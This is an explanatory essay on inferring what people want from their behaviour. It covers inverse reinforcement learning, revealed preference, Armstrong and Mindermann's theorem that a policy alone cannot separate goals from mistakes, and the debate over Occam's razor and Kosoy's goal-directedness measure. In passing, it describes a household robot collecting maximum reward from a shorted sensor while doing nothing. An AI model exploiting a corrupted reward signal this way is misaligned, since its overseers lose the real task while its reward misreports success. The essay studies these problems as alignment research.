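# Modelling human rationality when inferring what people want from what they do

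## Goals, decisions and mistakes: what has to be inferred

Inferring what people want from what they do is a problem in economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. To do this, an observer needs a rationality model, an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. The model has to cover mistakes as well as successes, because people forget things, misjudge them and act on false information.

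In a post on the Alignment Forum, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks from her house to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knows everything relevant, including the closing time, has to conclude that she did not go there for a drink and perhaps wanted a walk. An observer who allows that she may have been wrong about the hours will conclude that she wanted coffee. To help her the next day, the first observer would suggest a prettier route, while the second would tell her when the café opens.

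An observer can't see beliefs any more than preferences, so the same problem arises whenever people know less than the observer assumes. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Another person keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. A program that infers goals from her keystrokes might treat resetting passwords as her goal.

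### Policy, reward function, planner

A policy is a full description of what a person would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. A reward function describes what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias into the planner, so it includes a false belief about closing time or a bad memory for passwords. A decomposition is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy.

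In symbols, the setting is a Markov decision process without its rewards. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state, and a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of state and action. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, and a decomposition of $\pi$ is any pair $(p, R)$ for which

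$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows $\pi$, or some of it, and wants $R$. Since $p$ is also unknown, there is one equation for two unknowns.

The café fits into this notation with two states, open and closed, and two actions, going and staying at home. Suppose the person goes in both states. Here are two reward functions, with invented numbers:

| State and action | Reward if she wants a walk | Reward if she wants coffee |
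|---|---|---|
| Open, goes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Closed, goes | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Open, stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, stays at home | 0 | 0 |

With the walk rewards and a planner that picks the best action in each state, she goes whether the café is open or closed. She does the same with the coffee rewards and a planner that picks the best action as if the café were always open. The two combinations produce the same policy but different regret, which is the value lost by following that policy instead of the best one. She loses nothing if she wants a walk, but if she wants coffee, she loses 0.2 every time she finds the door locked.

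Watching her for longer would not be enough on its own. If she turns back whenever she sees a "closed" notice, coffee looks like the better guess, but only to an observer who already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she reads. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy does not determine the reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

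### What two established methods assume

Economists have the older method, revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to "start anew" in the theory of the consumer by defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. If a shopper takes X when she could have had Y, the economist records X as at least as good as Y for her. This works only if her choices are consistent, so she must not take X over Y on Monday and Y over X on Tuesday when both are available. Samuelson himself wrote in 1948 that a person's market behaviour reveals her preference pattern "if there is such a consistent pattern". Inferring what she wants from her choices requires more than consistency. The standard approach also assumes that she sees the options as they objectively are, and that the ordering her choices maximise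 is identical to the preferences in her mind, as Rubinstein and Salant explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008). The first assumption is false for the café-goer, and no set of choices, however consistent, can confirm the second.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies a similar idea to sequences of decisions. In reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function and the program searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible; IRL runs this backwards, from policy to reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". In the notation above, they fix the planner as one that always returns a best policy, which leaves only $R$ to find. Even then many reward functions fit. One of them gives zero to everything, and under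 it every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore pick the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from its rivals. A Bayesian version, which Steinhardt and Evans outline, makes the place of the rationality model easier to see. After watching actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the observer computes

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

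$P(R)$ is how plausible the observer found $R$ before seeing the person act. The other term, the rationality model, is the probability that someone with goals $R$ would take action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Researchers usually assume that the person tends to choose the best action but makes random mistakes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey IRL and its counterpart in econometrics, and describe both fields as inferring preferences on the assumption that people are rational.

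### Predicting, imitating and helping

How much that assumption matters depends on why the observer is making the inference. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour needs only the policy. Rawat and Rust point out that economists who summarise behaviour statistically, without trying to infer preferences, don't need to assume that anyone is rational. The same is true of imitation learning, in which a program learns to behave as a person does from examples of situations paired with the person's actions. If the café-goer walks to a locked door, a forecast that she will do so is accurate, and a robot that walks there too has imitated her well. But someone who wants to help her has to know whether she was disappointed to find the door locked.

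Estimating goals is often useful for prediction, because a reward function is usually much shorter to describe than a policy and carries over better to new surroundings. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data give little evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. These are predictions, which sales figures could one day confirm or refute. But Gillingham and colleagues also concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, which sales figures cannot settle. That conclusion depends on treating people's choices as a guide to their welfare. An economist who thought that buyers systematically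 misjudge running costs would have to recalculate the effect on welfare, even if every sales forecast came true.

Rubinstein and Salant imagine an extreme case of the gap between predicting people and helping them. A person has clear desires, which an observer could even measure, but she consistently acts so as to get as little of what she desires as possible. Perhaps her "operating system" has a fault, or she follows a rule of thumb that has nothing to do with her wishes. Her choices are still perfectly orderly, so an economist can write down a preference ordering that she maximises and use it to predict her choices without error. But this ordering is the exact reverse of what she wants, so a helper who relied on it would harm her every time.

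Describing behaviour as maximising something can still be useful. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson said that physicists find it useful to say that Galileo's ball rolls down the plane "as if to minimize the integral of action". This description helps them predict the ball's motion. It doesn't matter that the ball has no such aim, because nobody is trying to help it achieve one.

Good prediction can hide a wrong goal in less contrived cases too. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she simply enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 days out of 100. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but small errors about how the task leads to the goal can make it right on fewer than 99. An observer who ranks models by accuracy will then choose the one with the wrong goal. Closer observation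 might expose the difference, since the way a person studies can show that she is working towards something. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but offer a counterexample from the history of language modelling. Models that treated text as little more than a chain of words predicted it better than models built on trees, even though linguistic theory treats sentences as trees.

### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

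The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that inferring what people want would be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", the observer has no algorithmic limits and holds the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Questioning the person adds nothing, because the table already contains her answers to every question, however it is phrased and whatever happened to her that morning. Christiano considers the problem wide open, and very tough even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

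Machine learning usually measures progress by how accurate a model is, but an observer with the table already has a perfectly accurate model, so there is no accuracy left to gain. That model only imitates the person, going to the closed café, forgetting the passwords and taking the useless drug exactly as often as the person does. To do better, an assistant must depart from the table somewhere, and we can't use accuracy to decide where.

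Suppose the observer settles on a decomposition $(p, R)$ and builds an assistant that follows $\pi^*_R$, the best policy for $R$. The assistant acts differently from the person only where $\pi^*_R$ differs from her policy $\pi$, which is where the observer thinks she goes wrong. If the observer takes her planner to be perfect, $\pi$ is already a best policy for $R$ and the assistant has nothing to correct. If the observer blames a false belief about opening hours, the assistant keeps her at home when the café is shut and otherwise leaves her alone. If the observer thinks drinking coffee is itself a mistake because she wants to sleep well, the assistant steers her away from cafés. All three interpretations are compatible with the same table. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it determines which parts of her behaviour the assistant should discard and which it should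 keep.

A reward function estimated on the assumption that the person is perfectly rational can still be of some use to an assistant that works in new surroundings or has abilities the person lacks. But the assistant will also pursue every mistake that the observer misread as a wish.

Christiano expects a good error model to be hard to build. The ones he found in IRL were very simple, such as random noise in the observations of an expert's behaviour, or random choice that favours better actions. He describes human decisions as the product of a complicated set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled account of what the brain optimises would most likely be something close to "reproductive success", which would not help to identify what a particular person wants. He suspects that specifying how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is about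 as hard as modelling human behaviour completely. A program also cannot learn the error model in the usual way, because nobody has a measure of how well a model separates goals from mistakes. Enough progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, though Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. IRL has since succeeded at modelling route choice on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Most drivers know where they are going and how much a delay matters to them, so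 treating their choices as nearly right probably does little harm. Christiano doubts that the approach extends to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions reach beyond any simple domain.

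## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Christiano's observer has a complete table of what a person would do and still cannot infer what she wants from it. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this failure by proving that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Then $p$ returns $\pi$ for $R$.

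The theorem doesn't need this planner, which may look like a cheat because it describes someone whose wishes have no effect on what she does. An observer can choose a planner's output separately for each reward function. Let $p$ return a best policy for every reward function except $R$, and return $\pi$ for $R$. This describes a person who would pursue any goal flawlessly except the one she has. Such a person would be strange, but $p$ fits the behaviour as well as the first planner does.

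Armstrong and Mindermann add that any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could never produce $\pi$. If the observer fixes the planner in advance, as IRL does, usually only some reward functions lead to $\pi$, so behaviour rules out the rest.

### Why a neutral observer learns nothing

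The Bayesian version of IRL scores each reward function by the probability that someone with those goals would act as the person did. If the observer doesn't know the planner, she has to average over all the planners the person might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

For a planner that always returns the same policy for the same goals, $P(\pi \mid R, p)$ is 1 if $p(R) = \pi$ and 0 otherwise. The likelihood $P(\pi \mid R)$ is then the total prior probability of the planners that turn $R$ into $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the likelihood undefined without the prior $P(p)$, and they see this as an example of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

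Suppose an observer gives equal probability to every planner, meaning every function from reward functions to policies. If there are finitely many reward functions and $N$ possible policies, exactly one in $N$ planners sends a given reward function $R$ to a given policy $\pi$. So $P(\pi \mid R) = 1/N$ for every $R$, and observing $\pi$ doesn't change her beliefs about $R$. To learn what someone wants from their behaviour, she has to start by thinking some planners more likely than others.

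### Older ambiguities in IRL

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function, even when the person is perfectly rational. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the best policy or the order of preference. A helper who works from the doubled rewards therefore still does the right thing.

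Another ambiguity comes from watching someone in too few environments. A driver who takes the coast road every day may like the view or dislike the traffic on the motorway. If she still takes the coast road when the motorway is empty, liking the view becomes the more likely explanation. Amin and Singh, whose classification Armstrong and Mindermann follow, showed that an observer can remove this ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments.

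Neither remedy works when the planner is unknown. Rescaling is harmless because it preserves the order of preference, but when the planner is unknown, the same behaviour also fits the reverse order. Watching the driver on every possible road network does not help either, because the observer can count the network as part of the state. Everything the driver does on all the networks is then a single policy, and the theorem still applies.

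### Salad at noon, cake at night

Suppose a person eats salad at noon and cake at night every day, and nothing else she does is relevant. Four decompositions of her policy follow, using rewards of +1 and −1, with 0 for indifference.

| | Wants both | Weak at night | Script | Perverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, salad | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Noon, cake | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Night, salad | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
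| Night, cake | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Planner | Picks the best option | Picks the best option at noon, takes cake at night regardless | Salad at noon and cake at night, whatever the rewards | Picks the worst option |

All four planners, each given its own reward, produce the same two meals. In the "wants both" column, she gets what she wants at each meal. In "weak at night", she wants salad both times but lacks the self-control to choose it in the evening. In "script", she wants nothing and follows a routine. In "perverse", she wants cake at noon and salad at night, and always chooses the opposite.

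Now a helper has to choose her dinner. If he serves cake and she is weak at night, she gets −1 when she could have had +1, so the regret is 2. If he serves salad and she wants both, the regret is again 2. Either dish could therefore lead to a regret of 2.

He can reduce his worst-case regret by tossing a coin. Suppose he serves cake with probability $q$. If she wants both, her expected reward is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, so the regret is $2 - 2q$. If she is weak at night, the regret is $2q$. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it is exactly 1 when $q$ is one half. A fair coin therefore halves the worst case, but he then expects to lose 1 whichever of these two readings is true.

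Counting the readings that favour each dinner doesn't show which dinner is better either, because anyone can add more readings that fit equally well. Salad is the better dinner under two of the four readings and cake under only one. Adding a fifth, in which she wants cake at both meals, picks the worst option at noon and takes cake at night regardless, makes the count two each.

### The half-maximal regret bound

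The result for the coin holds far more generally. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies programs that learn from an unreliable reward signal. In one example, water from a shower causes a short circuit in a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reward just for standing there. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function turns this into the reward the robot observes. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

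The proof pairs each world with a reversed one. In the reversed world a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$, and the corruption function changes to match, so that the robot observes exactly the same numbers as before. It therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds. Say that it collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world. In the reversed world it collects $t - G$. Let $M$ be the most that any policy could collect in the original world and $m$ the least, so that the most available in the reversed world is $t - m$. The robot's regret is

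$$M - G \quad \text{in the original world,}$$
$$(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m \quad \text{in the reversed world.}$$

These add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Choosing the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the bound.

At dinner $M$ is +1 and $m$ is −1, so half the gap is 1, which is what the coin achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the bound over by treating the planner as the source of corruption. The planner takes the best policy for the true reward function and distorts it into the behaviour the observer sees. One reviewer of an earlier draft of their paper thought this step took little work and that the theorem was essentially the one Everitt and colleagues had already proved. The reviewer advised them to put more weight on simplicity.

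*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also finds a figure of one half, measuring regret as a share of the attainable value. Its simplest case has two states and two candidate reward functions, each rewarding a different state. No policy has a better worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under each candidate.

These bounds all describe the worst case and do not depend on how likely each reading is, so they do not imply that a helper will usually lose half of what is at stake. If he thinks she is ten times as likely to want both as to be weak at night, and ignores the other readings, he can serve cake and expect a regret of about 0.18. The bound applies to a helper with no grounds for such odds. It also gives little reason to hedge. If she wants both, a helper who tosses a coin every evening will serve her the wrong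 dinner about half the time, although most people would have guessed her wishes correctly.

To avoid the bound, Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption is limited. The robot is told that the signal is correct in certain safe states, such as the laboratory where its makers have checked the sensor, and only a certain number of the other states can be corrupt. Similarly, if the helper assumes that the salad-eater chooses well at noon, he can conclude that she prefers salad at noon. To infer what she prefers at dinner, he must also assume that her tastes stay the same through the day. Such assumptions are not always enough. Everitt and colleagues show that programs that use Bayesian reasoning about possible corruption can still have close to the maximum regret, even when corruption is limited and the environment is deliberately easy.

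### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

An observer might be able to recover the true goals by choosing the simplest decomposition that fits the behaviour. Scientists usually follow this principle, Occam's razor, when many theories fit their data. It is also the standard way around impossibility results like the one above, which hold only because they give every hypothesis equal weight. Some of the four readings also look more contrived than others, so simplicity might help to choose between them.

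Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An observer can turn complexity into a prior by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less likely.

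The length of the shortest program that produces a decomposition depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the decomposition we find sensible. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating a reward function, take short programs.

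They then construct three decompositions that fit any policy whatever, and call them degenerate:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$ combines a planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero for everything.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$ combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ combines a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with the negative of $R_\pi$.

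In the salad example these are "script", "wants both" and "perverse", with slightly different numbers. "Wants both" seems reasonable when it only has to explain two meals. Applied to her whole life, it implies that she wanted to forget every password she forgot, and that she wanted the café to be locked whenever she found it locked.

All three are nearly as simple as the simplest decomposition of $\pi$. Suppose that the simplest one needs $k$ bits. Running its planner on its reward function yields $\pi$, so a program for $\pi$ needs hardly more than $k$ bits. A few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. A few different lines turn $\pi$ into $R_\pi$ and attach a greedy planner, which is little more than a loop that compares rewards and keeps the highest. Each degenerate decomposition therefore needs at most $k + c$ bits, where $c$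 is the length of the extra code in bits.

This proof does not show how large $c$ is or whether any decomposition is simpler than the degenerate ones. The reviewer who played down the regret theorem also complained that the constants in the earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann could be large, and asked for an upper bound. The complaint has some force, because if $c$ is ten bits, the sensible decomposition could still be a thousand times more probable than every degenerate one.

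### Goals and their negatives

A different result is harder to escape, because it concerns the sensible decomposition itself. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. In words, $-p$ reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so $(-p, -R)$ fits it too. A program for the negative pair is the program for the original pair with two minus signs added, and adding two more gives back the original. Their complexities can therefore differ only by the cost of writing those signs. Whatever decomposition an observer arrives at, one with exactly opposite goals is almost equally simple. This is the person whom Rubinstein and Salant imagined, who consistently gets as little as possible of what she desires.

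An observer who always picks the shortest program won't reliably choose the correct version, because the programming language determines which version needs the extra minus signs and is therefore slightly longer. Economists write down utilities and maximise them, while control engineers write down costs and minimise them. A language with a built-in command for minimising would make the negative pair shorter.

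### Counting computing time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, and one of the degenerate decompositions looks slow. To choose an action, the greedy planner has to evaluate $R_\pi$ for each available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. A measure that also counts running time might exclude this decomposition.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither has any effect on $(p_\pi, 0)$, since its planner doesn't use the reward function and runs the policy only once. The logarithmic measure hardly affects the greedy pair either, because a hundredfold slowdown adds less than seven bits if the logarithm is to base 2.

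The measure that adds the full running time penalises the greedy pair, but a planner can avoid the penalty if it can read a reward function's source code as well as its outputs. The planner first checks whether the code has the form "1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise". If it does, the planner runs $\pi$ directly and skips the comparison. The same method works for the negative pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, which depends on the extra assumption that the planner can read source code. They need neither the method nor the assumption for $(p_\pi, 0)$.

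Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, is no better, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be and the zero reward function is as simple as a reward function can be. Some have suggested requiring the two parts to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard cases but allows mixtures of them. In the salad example, an observer could say that the woman follows a script at noon and that at night she wants to do exactly what she does.

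### Is the sensible decomposition more complex?

The degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum complexity. To conclude that a preference for simplicity misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible decomposition to be much more complex than that minimum, which they only conjecture. By "sensible" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that if anyone could define that formally, the problem would probably already be solved.

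Their main argument is that human biases are intricate. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an irrelevant number, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible decomposition has to include this anchoring effect, get its size right, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such a decomposition lets one compute how far every action falls short of the person's goals in every state. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail, and the shortfall they imply is either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

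Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail is not in the behaviour. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between people within one culture, and the same person can change her mind after hearing an argument. Someone who knows the policy completely would therefore still have to make many choices to reach one particular decomposition. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as suggestive but not a proof.

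The earlier draft formalised the conjecture as an assumption that a person's biases remain complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, then found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and raised the score.

### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the argument proves too much, because it would also show that we cannot use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics.

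The same argument can be made about physics. The policy becomes the complete sequence of events in the universe, $E$, the reward function becomes the initial conditions, $C$, and the planner becomes the laws of nature, $L$, so that $L(C) = E$. Degenerate pairs exist here too. The universe might have begun as an empty void, with a single law stating that $E$ then happens. Or the initial conditions might already contain all of $E$, with laws that do nothing. By the same reasoning, both pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. The real laws are complicated and contain more information than the events do, and physicists have not finished finding them. So if the argument about preferences is sound, we should also doubt that Occam's razor can lead us to the right physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

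He then questions the conjecture, suggesting that the sensible decomposition may be the simplest way of generating the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't rule this out. They build the degenerate decompositions out of the policy. If the shortest program for the policy is the sensible planner running on the sensible reward function, every degenerate decomposition contains that program plus some extra code, so the sensible decomposition would be the simplest.

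On this view, none of the three supporting arguments succeeds. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, and the first argument must show that the sensible decomposition is more complicated than the shortest program for that behaviour. The decomposition does contain information that the policy lacks, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. The search for a theory of rationality has been long, but so has the search for a theory of physics, and in neither case did anybody go through all possible theories in order of length.

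### Replies from Armstrong and Shah

Armstrong responds to the physics comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* by arguing that physicists can ignore differences between theories that make the same predictions. The example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity prescribes. No observation can distinguish this theory from general relativity, so an engineer who believes in the angels will build the same satellites. Differences between sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour do matter, because a machine that maximises one set may do the opposite of a machine that maximises another. A commenter on the post gives the example of one program that classifies a person's coffee drinking as a mistake and another that classifies her never having tried heroin as a mistake.

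Kokotajlo argues that physicists need more than predictions, because they also ask what would have happened if things had been different, for instance if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. The theory of the empty void implies that posting the codes would have been perfectly safe, because under its law $E$ happens whatever the initial conditions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Kokotajlo, and thinks that someone who chose laws and initial conditions purely for simplicity and fit probably could not rely on them to answer such questions.

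So the comparison with physics is stronger than Armstrong allows, though another participant in the discussion pointed out a remaining difference. The laws of nature apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains a vast number of examples of how they act on different inputs. A person has only one reward function and one policy. To learn how her planner works from similar examples, we would have to see how she would act if she had other people's goals.

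Armstrong defends the conjecture by arguing that a sensible decomposition generates both the policy and a complicated map of the person's biases, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that generates both. He compares it to a compressed file of two detailed pictures, which must be larger than a file of one unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the general claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. Kokotajlo replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. If people really do work by running the decomposition's planner on its reward function, the map of biases adds almost no length. Armstrong grants that this is possible but says that any method of deriving the biases from the policy would have to be simple, and that nobody has found one.

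That last point is weaker than it sounds, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a procedure's description and ignores its running time. "Find the shortest program that generates this policy, then read off its planner and reward function" is a short procedure, but nobody knows what it would return, because there is no general method for finding shortest programs. The failure of philosophers and economists to find a procedure they could use therefore tells us little about what this one would return.

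The procedure's weak spot is the step of reading off the planner and the reward function, which assumes that the shortest program contains two such parts. Shah doubts this. He finds it plausible that physics really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions, but he would be very surprised if people had a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. If they don't, the shortest program for their behaviour has some other structure, and the simplest planner and reward function will probably be a degenerate pair attached to it. Shah adds that a great many decompositions must be about as simple as the right one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the right one were the simplest. Kokotajlo answers that most of those alternatives are the right one with something pointless added, so a search for the simplest would never choose them.

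The conjecture now depends on how the brain works, and Kokotajlo's view of that is close to Shah's. Kokotajlo expects better theories of the mind to describe many components, and people to then argue about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. He also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, though not for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. So the conjecture is probably true, but Shah's reason for believing it is better than the original three reasons.

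### What is left without the conjecture

Even if the conjecture is false, the negative pair remains. Kokotajlo responds that parts of any theory can be inverted so that the changes cancel out, and yet Occam's razor works well elsewhere. But in those other cases the inverted theory gives the same answers, at least about what will happen, so it doesn't matter which version people hold. It matters to a helper, because he would serve the other dinner if he accepted the negative pair.

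How badly this affects the helper depends on how he uses simplicity. Suppose that the negative pair takes three more bits to describe in his language and that he considers only these two readings, so the negative pair has a probability of one in nine. If he serves the dinner that the likelier reading recommends, his expected regret is two ninths, or about 0.22, which is much lower than with the coin. But the three-bit difference comes from his choice of language, and somebody whose language favoured minimising would get the same odds for the opposite dinner.

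A commenter called Veedrac raised a different objection, which Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* tries to answer. Even if $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ are equally simple as mathematical functions, a physical person who competently pursues something good may not be as simple as one who pursues something bad and fails at it with perfect consistency. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. We can choose a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation people place on one another, not a fact about a person in this sense. People make this interpretation using an instinct for empathy which they share and which a machine may lack. Veedrac's objection doesn't affect the theorems, because it appeals to what goes on inside a person and the theorems concern only what she does.

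Using simplicity as a guide here is also open to question. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and criticises discussions of Occam's razor for rarely asking whether it leads to good decisions. It quotes a recent defence by Sterkenburg, which uses statistical learning theory to justify the razor without assuming that the truth is simple. That theory is mainly about keeping prediction errors small, which is a good reason to prefer simple models for forecasting behaviour. But every decomposition of a known policy already predicts it perfectly, so this kind of defence gives the helper no basis for choosing between decompositions.

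### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) argues that behaviour can reveal goals, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that this is essentially impossible. Kosoy proposes comparing the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour it explains. A goal has some explanatory value if it is short and the behaviour it accounts for is complicated. For example, a chess program may need many pages of code to play well, while the rules for winning fit on one page.

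To make this exact, let $K$ be Kolmogorov complexity and let $U$ be a utility function, which plays the role of the reward function here. The agent also has beliefs about its environment, which cost $D$ bits to specify, roughly speaking. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are some $U$ and some beliefs such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by their standard satisfies

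$$K(\pi') \ge K(U) + D + g.$$

So $g$ is high when the goal and the beliefs are short to write down, but any policy that does as well at the goal is long.

The definition excludes the degenerate goal of doing whatever the agent already does. Since $\pi$ does as well as itself, the inequality applies to it too, and $g$ can't exceed $K(\pi) - K(U)$. If $U$ rewards following $\pi$, the two complexities are about equal, so $g$ is close to zero. The definition also excludes the negative goal, $-U$. If $\pi$ is very good at achieving $U$, it is very bad at achieving $-U$, so even a trivial policy does at least as well, and $g$ is low or negative.

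Kosoy's definition does break the tie between a goal and its opposite, because it gives credit for success and none for consistent failure. Nothing in the behaviour itself counts against the perverse reading. The definition excludes that reading through a fairly mild assumption about planners. Most people would readily accept this assumption, but it still favours one decomposition over another that fits the behaviour equally well. It is therefore a normative assumption, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

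Kosoy also conjectured that an agent with high enough $g$ has essentially one utility function. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked what happens if the utility function changes only in situations that the agent never brings about. The same policy stays optimal, so the utility function is not unique. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested repairs. Another reader gave a second counterexample, in which always taking the same action is the best policy for two quite different utility functions. That policy is so simple that it has no intelligence by Kosoy's measure, but the reader suspected, and could not show, that the problem persists for complicated policies.

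Another worry is that some powerful agents may have a low $g$. A simple policy cannot have a high $g$, and a program that searches all possible plans for the best one is short, however well it performs. Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the version without limits on computing is only a toy model, and that a realistic one would use a measure of complexity that accounts for computing time.

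The choice of prior can also bring back the degenerate goal. In the discussion of *PreDCA*, Kosoy's protocol for inferring a user's utility function, one participant considers an AI that treats all sequences of actions as equally likely beforehand. Such an AI might conclude that the user's goal is to act exactly as a copy of her own brain would. The proposed remedy is a prior that favours simple policies.

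MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give algorithms for measuring goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They adapt their measure from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Anyone who uses the measure has therefore made an assumption about how people turn goals into actions before looking at any behaviour.

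Kosoy also responds to the objection that different goals can lead to the same best policy. She says the AI need not identify the utility function, as long as it ends up doing well by that function. This fits the salad-eater's helper, who needs to choose the right dinner but doesn't need a complete account of her wishes. But it helps him only if the candidate goals mostly lead to the same dinner, and "wants both" and "weak at night" do not. The salad-eater's policy is also far too simple for the measure to favour either explanation, so someone who thinks that cake at night is a lapse has to say what makes it one.

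## Deciding what counts as a mistake

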